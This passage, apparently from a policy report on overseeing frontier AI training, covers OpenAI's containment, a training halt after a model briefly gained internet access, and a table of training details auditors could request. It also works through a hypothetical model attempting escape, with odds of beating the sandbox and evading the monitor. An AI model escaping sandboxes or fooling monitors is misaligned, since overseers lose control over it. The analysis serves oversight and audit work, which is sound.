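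During training, OpenAI relies mainly on containment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that it depends more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring at this stage because alignment is less certain. By November 2026 it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company halted training of its most capable models in September, after one briefly got limited internet access, and resumed it on 1 October without internet access. Three weeks later, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

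Reviewers also have to ask whether the safeguards could fail together. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model has a 10% chance of attempting an escape, the sandbox fails against 5% of attempts, and the monitor misses 10%. If the failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 0.05%. But a model skilled enough to get out of the sandbox may also be better at evading the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the attempts that beat the sandbox, the chance is five times as high, at 0.25%.

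### What developers should disclose

Developers will not publish everything, and an auditor couldn't read it all anyway. The experiments give reasons to ask for some details before others.

| Item | Finding that justifies it |
|---|---|
| Learning rate, schedule and number of epochs for each stage | A much lower rate removed most of the misalignment in GPT-4o; memorization during fine-tuning rose with both the rate and the number of epochs |
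| Optimizer, with its constants and implementation | Muon and AdamW swapped places after fine-tuning as pretraining data increased; the standard version of Muon can have a different bias from the exact one |
| Repeated text in the data, and how the developer removed it | Removing duplicates cut memorized output by a factor of ten |
| Source of any text or scores produced by other models | Misalignment passed to students through a teacher's probabilities, even when the student wrote the text |
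| Rewards, and exactly what the graders could see | A reward for a playful style favoured goblins; some of OpenAI's graders could see the model's reasoning |
| Number of runs, including failed and discarded ones | One recipe with a good average failed in 12 of 59 runs |
| Departures from the plan, such as restarts | K2-Horizon's largest model returned to a checkpoint earlier than the latest one 40 times |

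Most of these items would fit on a page, and some are single numbers. The rewards are the hardest to ask for, because they may be trade secrets and a short description can leave out what matters, as it would have in the goblin case. A developer could give the AI Office access to the reward itself, so that its staff can score their own test answers and see which score highest. The number of runs is the easiest item to disclose, but the Commission's form has no field for it.

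Auditors who want to repeat a training run exactly need to know the random seed, the software versions and the hardware. The seed's value itself doesn't help anyone who only wants to know how the model is likely to behave.
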